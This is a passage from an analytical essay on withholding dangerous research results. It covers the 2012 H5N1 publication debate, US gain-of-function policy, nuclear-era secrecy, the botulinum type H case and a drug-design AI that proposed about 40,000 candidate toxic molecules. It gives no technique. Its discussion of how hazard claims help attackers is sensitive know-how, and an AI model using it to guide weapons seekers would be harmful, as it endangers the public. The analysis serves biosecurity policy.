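There is evidence that the board came to see Fouchier's virus as less dangerous. In January its members wrote that one of the viruses had remained highly pathogenic, but in March most of them no longer thought the mutations in the paper produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. In a public statement, NSABB (2012) said additional information had changed its assessment of the risks and benefits. But this change of view about Fouchier's virus can't explain the reversal on Kawaoka's paper, because the board already knew in January that his virus was not highly pathogenic and had recommended redaction anyway.

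The benefits may also have looked larger by March. Kawaoka thought that the board had come to understand the public health implications better. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his group had been able to explain how few changes would give circulating H5N1 viruses the surface protein that let his virus spread. According to the majority, new field data that was not public at the time also supported this. The minority, however, doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Kawaoka had also suggested that looking for the traits that mutations produce was more important than looking for specific mutations, which makes a published list of mutations somewhat less valuable.

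The argument from benefits also has a gap. Even if surveillance laboratories need the mutation data, that is a reason to publish it openly only if they can't get it privately. The board had counted on controlled access to give them the data. Larger benefits were a stronger reason not to withhold the details from everyone, but they didn't by themselves make redaction a bad idea if the access system worked.

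That system was no longer an option when the board voted. Maher reports that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. NPR's reporter, in the article WRVO carried, called this "one big reason" it seemed important to the board to publish everything. CIDRAP News also reported that the discussions after December had led to the conclusion that nobody could develop a sharing mechanism quickly, if at all, although Patterson wrote that work on one was continuing. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought nobody should have funded the research, also considered the decision a practical one. He said that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

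The loss of the middle option can't be the whole explanation either, because all 18 voting members faced the same choice and six of them preferred that Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions stay unpublished. The members disagreed mainly about how dangerous the details were.

The record best supports a combination of two reasons. Redaction failed because nobody could deliver the withheld part to the people who needed it. Most members then chose full publication over none because they judged the danger less immediate than they had thought. It is unclear how much weight each member gave to these reasons, partly because the security briefing was classified. The case is also only weak evidence that redaction can't work in general, since no one tried it with a working access system.

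### What US policy did next

The government released a new policy on dual-use research on 29 March, while the board was meeting. It moved the main decision much earlier by requiring federal agencies to review proposed and existing projects that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and could have any of seven worrying effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that this would have identified the H5N1 experiments when the scientists first proposed them. If serious risks remained after other precautions, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw its funding. Ebright welcomed the early review but saw no provision for independent checks on the agencies' decisions.

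In February 2013 the health department added stricter funding conditions for experiments expected to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals through the air. Among other things, the researchers had to expect to share the results broadly. This was almost the reverse of the board's advice in 2011. Officials weren't supposed to fund an experiment if they expected to have to hide part of the result.

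The condition later became looser. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. Its guidance of January 2017, which set the terms for lifting the pause, required that results be "responsibly communicated". Epstein explains the change as a recognition that sharing some results broadly could make misuse more likely. The new wording allowed for withholding but didn't create a system for giving withheld results to selected people. (Later systems for controlled access to biological data come up in the section on who can check the part that is withheld.)

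The health department evaluated only four projects under the framework it adopted in December 2017. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein contrasts this small number with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of this research.

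In May 2024 the government merged its rules on dual-use research and on enhanced pandemic pathogens into one policy. Like the earlier versions, it covered only government-funded research and required the benefits to justify the risks. A year later President Trump called for a stricter policy and ordered the NIH and other funders to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly, work that gives a pathogen new harmful properties.

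This led to the July 2026 funding ban, which is not limited to a list of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that work that might fall under the ban can still get funding after an independent body reviews it, while violations can make researchers or institutions ineligible for up to five years. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such research, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

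Agencies have 120 days, until November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. It quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, as worrying that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The government also wants to manage the risks of privately funded research, but it needs Congress to pass a law.

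US funding rules have less influence over scientists who can find money elsewhere. After the earlier restrictions, Fouchier said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and continued his studies with European Union funding.

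## Does knowing that something is possible already help an attacker?

The NSABB's advice of 2011 assumed that the conclusion of the H5N1 papers was much less useful to an attacker than the methods. The history of weapons gives some reason to doubt this. A hazard claim can prove to an attacker that something is possible, draw his attention to an option he had ignored, or narrow his search for a method, all without containing the technique. (Bostrom's idea hazards and attention hazards cover much of this ground.)

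### Proof that it can be done

Physicists argued about this in 1939. They had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

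In March Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had reached the same result at Columbia University, thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had published the number of neutrons per split, and a chain reaction depended on that number. Joliot refused to wait, and in April his group published an estimate of between three and four.

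The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, though it contained no bomb design. One of them decided to warn the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Weart concludes that the paper prompted officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Its estimate of the neutrons released per fission was too high, since the true figure is about 2.5. People decide whether to start a project based on what they believe, so even an inaccurate claim can prompt one.

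Other physicists would probably have measured the number before long. But the original experiment took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, and only the Columbia group was doing a similar one. Szilard's plan might therefore have gained some time when war was only months away.

A working weapon is the most convincing proof that one can be built. Stalin authorized a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their own bomb four years later. A 1995 review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books includes knowing that the bomb would work among the scientists' advantages. They also had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, so it is hard to tell how much time they saved by knowing that a bomb was possible.

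The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because the leaked details were wrong. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes a Soviet weapons scientist's research, which was based largely on the Russian presidential archive. Intelligence about American work first got Soviet scientists interested in the weapon. Fuchs had also passed on early American designs, but Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to build a practicable bomb from one of them and failed. The first hydrogen bomb they tested, in 1953, was an original Soviet design. The leaked material gave them some ideas, but the news that the Americans were interested seems to have mattered more, even though the Americans hadn't yet proved that such a bomb was possible.

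### Drawing an attacker's attention

The best-known evidence that warnings can attract attackers is a letter attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda. The letter, dated 15 April 1999 and addressed to the group's military commander, was on a computer that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained after the fall of the Taliban. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that people could easily make them from readily available materials.

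Other sources fit this account. MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media, reports that Zawahiri's computer from an al-Qaeda office in Kabul contained many messages to his collaborators. Harmouch (2026) writes in *The Washington Quarterly* that Zawahiri oversaw the group's nuclear and biological efforts, so he was in a position to act on the idea. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) go further in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, stating that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its biological programme.

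That may be too strong. Harmouch describes a longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which bin Laden called a religious duty, so the warnings didn't create the wish for such weapons. Zawahiri also can't have meant literally that nobody in al-Qaeda had heard of biological weapons. The claim that they were easy to make seems to have caught his attention. Officials who stress how easy an attack would be, perhaps to get money for defence, may therefore do more harm than those who say only that the danger exists.

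Lewis and colleagues also give an older example. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan learned that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and this inspired its own programme.

Drawing attention can be harmful even when specialists already know everything in the warning. In 2018 a research team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) points out that anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew that laboratories could assemble large poxviruses, because others had assembled far larger genomes. But most people wouldn't have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with deadly viruses without the news articles about the horsepox paper, which pointed out the connection.

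The horsepox team said that one benefit of its work was proving that it could be done. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this justification because scientists could use it to defend many experiments that create a new pandemic risk in order to show that the risk exists.

### Narrowing the search

A claim can also reveal which approaches are worth trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker knows of ten equally promising approaches, only one of which works, and each takes a year to test. He will need five and a half years on average to find the right one. If a warning lets him rule out eight of them, the average falls to a year and a half, even though nobody has told him how to carry out any of the steps.

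During the Second World War, not knowing that something was possible may have held back German reactor research. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi objected at first, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked him. German scientists later measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

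Weart suggests that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, since a reactor is still a long way from a bomb. But knowing only that carbon works would have been enough to correct the German mistake, so removing just the methods section from Fermi and Anderson's paper would have left in the result, which a rival programme needed most.

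The conclusion the NSABB wanted to publish also narrowed the search somewhat, because it identified H5N1 as a virus that can become transmissible between mammals. An attacker would still have had to find out which mutations were needed, so the redaction would have withheld much more than in the carbon case.

### When silence gives the secret away

If a claim is this useful, a scientist might prefer to publish nothing, and American physicists tried that too. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers and planned to publish them later with their original dates, so that the authors wouldn't lose credit. Within weeks the committee had stopped almost all American publication on fission.

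In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart the Soviet Union's own research.

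Flerov's reasoning was sound, but his letter may not have changed anything. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The New York Review of Books also doubts that the letter alone would have been enough. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, which helped make Stalin think seriously about resuming the work.

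Flerov could infer from the silence that other countries had something to hide, but not what they had found. He couldn't learn from it that carbon was a suitable material for a reactor, or what was in a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton had agreed to delay. That paper described the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner hadn't realized this. The physicists had revealed a form of the hazard claim while protecting the technique.

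Flerov noticed the gap because an active field had stopped publishing. He would hardly have noticed one missing paper, but a paper with an announced redaction is much more conspicuous. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts to impose secrecy can backfire, because a public argument about whether to release a finding spreads the finding, reveals to attackers which approaches experts consider most dangerous, and rewards researchers who want notoriety or citations.

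### An attacker's decision, with invented numbers

These cases show that a claim can help an attacker, but not when it will. A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that an attacker will make an attempt if

believed chance of success × payoff > cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker values success at 5 and an attempt takes effort worth 1 on the same scale. He will try only if he believes his chance of success is above 1/5, or 20 percent. If he believes it is 10 percent, his expected payoff is 0.5, which is less than the effort, so he does nothing. If a convincing report raises his belief to 50 percent, his expected payoff rises to 2.5 and he makes the attempt, even though the report didn't contain the technique.

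Another attacker already believed he had a 45 percent chance of success. He expected to gain 2.25 and was going to try anyway, so the same report doesn't change his decision.

Publishing the technique also lowers the cost of an attempt. Suppose a group with less skill and money would have to spend 4 to develop the method itself. Even if proof that it can be done raises the group's estimate of its chance of success to 50 percent, the group won't try, because the expected gain of 2.5 is less than the cost of 4. If someone then publishes the technique and the cost falls to 1, the group makes an attempt.

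| Attacker | What he learns | Believed chance | Chance × payoff | Cost | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, skilled | Nothing | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Doubtful, skilled | The claim, with proof | 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Already convinced, skilled | Nothing | 45% | 2.25 | 1 | Yes |
| Already convinced, skilled | The claim, with proof | 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Unskilled | The claim, with proof | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | No |
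| Unskilled | The claim, proof and technique | 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |

In this example, redaction stops the unskilled group but not the doubtful attacker, and it does not affect whether the already convinced attacker tries. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. Redaction could also slow down the convinced attacker, who would have to work out the technique himself, but the model only covers whether he tries.

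Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. If the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, scientists can widely share information about a danger that is easy to discover, because those attackers probably know about it or will soon find it. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicizing even an easy discovery is risky, because a lot of them would never have made it.

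The model leaves out attention, since someone who has never considered an attack doesn't calculate its chances. It also leaves out defenders, whose decisions depend on their beliefs too. A government that doubts a threat won't pay to prepare for it. After the mousepox paper of 2001, researchers began developing drugs against smallpox because the result suggested that a vaccine might not be enough. A claim that would persuade a doubtful attacker to act can also persuade a doubtful health ministry, which usually has more money.

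### Is a written method enough?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have studied past biological weapons programmes, doubt the assumption made so far that an attacker who reads a technique can use it. They emphasize *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something, often alongside someone who already can, and rarely manage to write down. For example, a baker can read in a recipe that she should knead dough until it is ready, but she learns from practice what ready dough feels like.

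If they are right, both the claim and the details may matter less than people fear. A published method would help an unskilled group only a little. Proof that a weapon is possible might still persuade the group to try, but its chance of success would be far lower than it believed, and it would probably fail. Zawahiri's letter fits this, since he was repeating other people's claims that the weapons were simple to make.

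The Soviet atomic bomb supports part of this argument. Even with Fuchs's detailed description, Soviet scientists had to check everything themselves, and the state had to find uranium, build factories and produce large quantities of very pure graphite. But the scientists repeated the work partly because they weren't sure they could trust the description, so this is only weak evidence about tacit skill. A bomb also needs much more industry than a virus does.

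The need for tacit knowledge does not stop attackers who already have it. Resnik notes that the FBI eventually named Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher at a US Army institute, as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, although he died before any trial. A government can also hire people with the necessary training. Even a failed attempt could be dangerous if the attacker is working with a contagious virus and infects himself.

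The obstacle may also shrink. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* warns that the risk of misuse may rise as biotechnology becomes more powerful and accessible. The horsepox team, for example, didn't need the skill to make its DNA fragments because it bought them from a company. Esvelt points out that most groups able to assemble such fragments can't synthesize them. AI models may also make some kinds of expertise easier to obtain, as discussed in the section comparing them with viruses. A published method that most readers can't use today will still be available if the necessary skills become more common.

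The tacit knowledge argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an untrained group could follow a published method now, but it does much less to justify printing the method permanently.

### How to weigh a disclosure

Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to ask how much a finding adds to what is already widely available, and to compare how much it would help people with good and bad intentions. They liken a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a single piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece might be practical know-how, so a frank account of why an experiment kept failing could help an attacker more than the formal methods section.

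Lewis and colleagues also recommend caution when nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, because underestimating a catastrophe usually does more harm than overestimating it. In March 2012, the majority of the NSABB took nearly the opposite position, with a presumption in favour of open publication. Lewis and colleagues accept that secrecy can also do harm. They suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in the H5N1 case, because withholding the details "helps" the wild virus by making it harder to monitor.

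They think the argument for raising the alarm has to meet a higher standard for mousepox. The worst case is the deliberate release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, and the mousepox paper gave a motivated attacker much more of the necessary information.

They want more options between full openness and secrecy, such as verifying who gets access to the information. Another option is to publish a result without highlighting how someone could misuse it, or in jargon that professional scientists understand easily. Publishing this way reduces the attention hazard, but it is a poor way to warn officials and other people outside the field.

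Esvelt wants experts from several fields to review risky experiments confidentially before scientists do them. He thinks reviewers could have suggested safer ways to get the benefits of the horsepox work. The team might have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine candidate without mentioning that it was synthetic, which would have hidden that the synthesis was possible as well as how it was done. Alternatively, other researchers could have learned from the assembly of a similarly sized virus with no especially deadly relative.

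He also asks authors and journalists not to cite or link to hazardous details that are already public, because each link makes them a little easier to find. He leaves the citations out of his own paragraph about such material.

But Esvelt doesn't favour secrecy in every case. He and his colleagues worked on gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations. Before publishing their method, they consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that it would be difficult to misuse. The changes spread slowly over generations, scientists can easily detect them by sequencing, and a later gene drive can overwrite them. The group then published openly, partly because people deserve a say in decisions that affect their environment.

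He regrets the publicity about horsepox, but he also uses the case to argue that companies should screen all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Better screening would make an attack harder even for someone who has read every published method. But governments and companies would have to pay for it, and they are unlikely to unless someone tells them the danger is real.

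## What does a reader lose when the method is missing?

Scientists normally use the methods section to check whether a reported danger is real, which a government needs to know before it pays for a defence. Suppose a consumer group reports that a popular smoke alarm stays silent in a third of fires. If the group explains how it tested the alarms, a rival laboratory can repeat the test. An engineer may notice that the testers had kept the alarms in a damp shed, which could explain the failures. Readers may also discover that every test fire smouldered slowly, so the result might not apply to a pan of burning oil. An owner who knows which fires the alarm misses can buy a second alarm that detects them.

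Without the method, readers can't repeat the test, look for mistakes, judge how far the result generalizes or choose a suitable defence. The virologists who objected to redaction in 2011 were worried mainly about defence. Readers have to take the research group's word for the result, so how much they should believe it depends on who reported it. Peer reviewers can still read the full version in confidence, but they don't normally repeat the experiment.

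### How much should a reader believe a report?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let p be the reader's initial probability that a danger is real, t the chance that the source would report it if it is real, and f the chance that the source would report it if it isn't. After reading the report, the reader should believe that the danger is real with probability

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

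Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. A careful source would report a real danger 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. After reading the report, the reader puts the chance at 69 percent, since (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

Another source has a motive to raise alarms, perhaps because it wants funding or sells protective equipment. Like the careful source, it reports real dangers 90 percent of the time, but it also reports a danger 60 percent of the time when none exists. After its report, the reader's probability that the danger is real is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or only 27 percent. If an independent checker as reliable as the careful source then confirms the report, that probability rises to 77 percent.

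The same figures are easier to follow as counts. Imagine 1,000 possible dangers, of which 200 are real.

| What the reader knows | Real dangers left | False dangers left | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The careful source reports it | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| The source with a motive reports it | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| The source with a motive reports it and the checker confirms it | 162 | 48 | 77% |

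The jump to 77 percent assumes that the check is independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to make a mistake when the first source has made one. A checker who only reread the source's data, or used the same faulty equipment, would not be independent. If the checker confirms whatever the source reports, the check adds nothing, and the reader's estimate should stay at 27 percent. If an independent check fails to confirm the report, the estimate should drop to 4 percent, because only 18 of the 450 reported dangers that the checker rejects are real.

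Any competent reader can check a claim when the source publishes its method, but a source that withholds the method decides, in practice, whether anyone can check the claim.

### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Botulinum toxin, which comes from bacteria, is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists sort it into types by which antibodies, called antitoxins, neutralize it. An antitoxin against one type doesn't work against the others, so existing treatments will probably fail against a new type. In 2013 scientists knew of seven types, A to G, and had found no new one since 1970.

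That October, Stephen Arnon's group at the California Department of Public Health announced an eighth type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. Barash and Arnon (2013), in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum*, used tests in mice to identify it and named it type H. In a companion paper, *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene*, Dover, Barash and colleagues (2014) reported that the toxin's gene differed substantially from the seven known ones, though they noted that part of the toxin resembled type A.

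Neither paper included the gene's sequence. The scientists wanted to keep anyone from making the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database. In *Redaction of sensitive data*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier case of a life science publication redacting information over security concerns.

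The journal had asked David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, for advice on publishing the incomplete papers. In WGBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details on a Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014), he called the decision responsible and warned that there would be no defence if someone deliberately misused the new type. His accompanying editorial, *“Inconvenient Truths” in the Pursuit of Scientific Knowledge and Public Health* (2013), also presented the discovery as an eighth toxin and a dilemma. His advice was reasonable if the claim was true, but the argument for secrecy depended on a result that no other laboratory had checked.

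NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that, before publication, one of the journal's anonymous reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought that the paper had little value for medicine or biodefence without it. The reviewer suggested waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything.

Arnon's group also withheld the bacterial strain that made the toxin. In May 2012, Arnon had met officials from the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Defense Department and the FBI. Robert Tauxe of the CDC later said that, as he understood it, the officials had not recommended withholding the sequence. According to Leonard Smith, an Army scientist at the meeting, they did ask for the strain, to test vaccines and stockpiled treatments against it. In September 2012, an NIH official wrote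 to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks stayed unproductive. The CDC had first asked for the strain in 2011 and didn't receive it until January 2014.

Outside researchers had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked repeatedly for the sequence, and says that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel wondered whether type H was new or a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised a similar doubt in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014). He thought that some of the experiments were not decisive, and added that nobody could properly evaluate the discovery without access to the materials and data. The California department chose not to reply. The journal's editors replied that they had expected the group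 to share the strain and data with reputable scientists.

Readers also had some trouble judging who supported the decision to withhold the sequence. The department had told journalists that federal agencies requested it, but admitted in an April 2014 statement to NPR that this was untrue. The mistake mattered because a reader who can't see the evidence may reasonably take a request from several federal agencies as a sign that they have examined the danger and found it serious. In fact, the agencies had supported publication and had not been able to test the strain.

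### What the later tests changed

Once other scientists had the strain, the threat soon looked smaller. In December, Tauxe told Connecticut Public (2014) that the toxin seemed to be a natural combination of two existing ones and did not pose a new threat. When scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence that month, they already knew of early CDC results in which an existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin.

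The full results came out in June 2015. A team from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin found that type A and type B antitoxins together completely blocked the strain's toxins in mice and in cell cultures. Both were needed because the strain also makes ordinary type B toxin. The standard licensed treatment, which contains both antitoxins, also worked. The genetic analysis showed a hybrid with regions similar to types A and F, CIDRAP reported.

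Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, suggested that two competent laboratories got opposite results because the California group had used an older military antitoxin that may have lost some of its potency. She called this a guess. If she is right, the check worked because the CDC used a different antitoxin. A laboratory that borrowed California's supply might have confirmed the mistake, and its confirmation would have been much weaker evidence than the one in the Bayes example.

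There is no good evidence that Arnon's group exaggerated on purpose. Its members seem to have been sincerely worried, and Arnon guarded against hackers by keeping sequence data off the group's hard drives. But honest scientists can also raise false alarms if their antitoxin is weak. In the Bayes calculation, a high rate of false reports reduces a reader's confidence by the same amount whether the cause is faulty materials or a motive to exaggerate.

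Publishing the sequence would have let specialists recognize the hybrid much earlier and guess which antitoxin to try, but somebody still had to test the toxin itself. The CDC could have tested it in 2011 if it had received the strain, even with the sequence unpublished. Smith, the Army scientist, said his colleagues "could have had a jump on things".

Paul Keim, the former chairman of the NSABB, drew a similar distinction in a commentary on the 2015 results. He praised the journal for spreading the warning while removing the information an attacker would need. But he thought other laboratories could have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and received the sequence in confidence. Without the sequence, other scientists had to determine it again. Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that the restriction could expire after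 a set time. The California department replied that it doesn't usually deal with discoveries of this kind, and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

Even a careful journal may remove more than it needs to. Diggans, a speaker at a 2025 National Academies workshop, warned that the most risk-averse reviewers can have the most influence, because authors keep deleting information until every reviewer is satisfied. He wanted more formal norms about what counts as a significant information hazard.

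The scientific argument continued after 2015. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Arnon and Jason Barash from the original California group, accepts that type A antitoxin neutralizes the toxin. But it reports that a large part of the toxin is unlike any of the seven types, and proposes the name HA. Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* instead treats it as a combination of two existing toxins. In both accounts, the original claim that existing antitoxins don't work was wrong.

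### Forty thousand molecules on a computer

In the other case, the authors withheld the dangerous results themselves. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI software to propose new drugs for rare diseases. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how someone could misuse that technology. Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, had the software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

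The software proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances. The company's model predicted that some of the new substances would be more toxic than VX. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They withheld the new structures and the details of their approach, although the journal's reviewers could see those details.

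The company's result supports two claims, and readers can judge one much better than the other. The first is that someone can easily use drug-design software to design poisons. Specialists didn't need the list to believe this, because it followed from how such software works. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that drug designers' shock surprised him more than the finding did. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that almost anyone who does this kind of chemistry already knew it was possible.

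Readers had little evidence beyond the company's prediction for the second claim, that the list contains new molecules more dangerous than VX. The known weapons in the output show that the software can find real poisons, but not how many of the other molecules are poisons. Urbina acknowledged that there would be false positives but maintained that some of the molecules could well be more potent than VX. He and Ekins decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances.

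Critics thought this left open the main practical question of whether the software would help anyone develop a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work on tacit knowledge is discussed in the previous section, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes had often failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would help. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, doubted that more toxic compounds would make much difference, since existing chemical weapons are very toxic. Von Csefalvay expected virtually all of the proposed molecules to be useless in practice, and worried that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hinder research without making anyone safer.

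Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, defended the decision to stop there, saying that once the authors had demonstrated a potential threat, they were obliged not to push it further. He has a good point, because making the molecules to test their toxicity would have meant creating possible chemical weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that software able to produce so many candidates so quickly could speed up weapons development despite the remaining difficulties.

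The company could have had the list examined without publishing it. Chemists could have looked at a sample of the structures in confidence and estimated how many were plausible. The company could also have published how often its software wrongly labels harmless compounds as toxic. Either test would have helped readers judge the second claim without requiring anyone to make a new poison.

After the commentary came out, officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council questioned the company on a video call and asked for the list. Ekins refused, and he also turned down other scientists who asked. He explained in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that it was bad enough to have published an article that "tell[s] people how to do it", and that he didn't want to be responsible if chemists then picked the easiest molecules and made them. The list stayed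 encrypted on a computer without an internet connection.

Ekins's caution was understandable, but it kept outsiders from correcting the claim about the new molecules the way the CDC had corrected the claim about type H. In September 2022 the claim about the molecules still rested on the company's predictions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Radiolab that she found the commentary "a little bit too alarmist", but she couldn't examine the molecules either, so she had to base this on experience with other weapons.

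Some summaries described the predictions as facts. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press release from the university where one of the authors works, called the 40,000 molecules "highly toxic" without adding that this was a prediction. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, introduced a podcast by describing thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as VX. Summaries often exaggerate papers that are published in full, too, but when the data is public, a sceptical chemist can check the molecules and show which ones don't fit the description.

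### Errors in the other direction

In both cases critics suspected that the danger was overstated, and for type H they were largely right. Without the method, readers can also miss a danger that a paper understates. Rummel pointed out that without even a partial sequence, other laboratories couldn't adapt their tests to recognize type H. Patients with the toxin could have gone undetected, and doctors might have concluded that it was rarer than it was.

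Tauxe's statement that there was no new threat was somewhat too reassuring. Antitoxin works against the new toxin, but less well than against the standard toxins. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review article, puts the difference at between 20-fold and more than 500-fold, depending on the antitoxin. Fan and colleagues calculated that a single vial might not be enough for some patients. Scientists could discover this because they had the strain and the sequence by then.

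The drug-design result could also understate the danger, because Urbina and Ekins stopped after one night's work and a more determined group might get further. Readers can't tell from the commentary whether the company's predictions are more likely to be too high or too low.

Bayes' rule also applies to reassuring reports. Suppose a reader again starts with a 20 percent estimate that a danger is real, and a source tests for it and reports finding nothing. If the test misses 10 percent of real dangers and correctly clears 90 percent of false ones, the reader's estimate should fall to about 3 percent. If it misses half of the real dangers instead, the estimate should fall only to about 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but a reader of a real report who doesn't know the method can't tell how often the test misses real dangers, and so can't tell how far to lower the estimate.

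People are also less likely to check a reassuring report. Officials spent more than two years asking for the type H strain because the claim alarmed them. If Arnon's group had announced that an unusual toxin responded well to treatment and withheld the details, officials would have had much less reason to ask. Redaction is therefore probably more likely to leave an understated danger uncorrected than an overstated one.

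## What evidence can show a dangerous AI capability without the technique?

Like readers of the type H papers, people who read that an AI model can help with biological weapons usually can't check the claim. But a company that tests a model can publish several kinds of evidence, some of which reveal very little about the technique.

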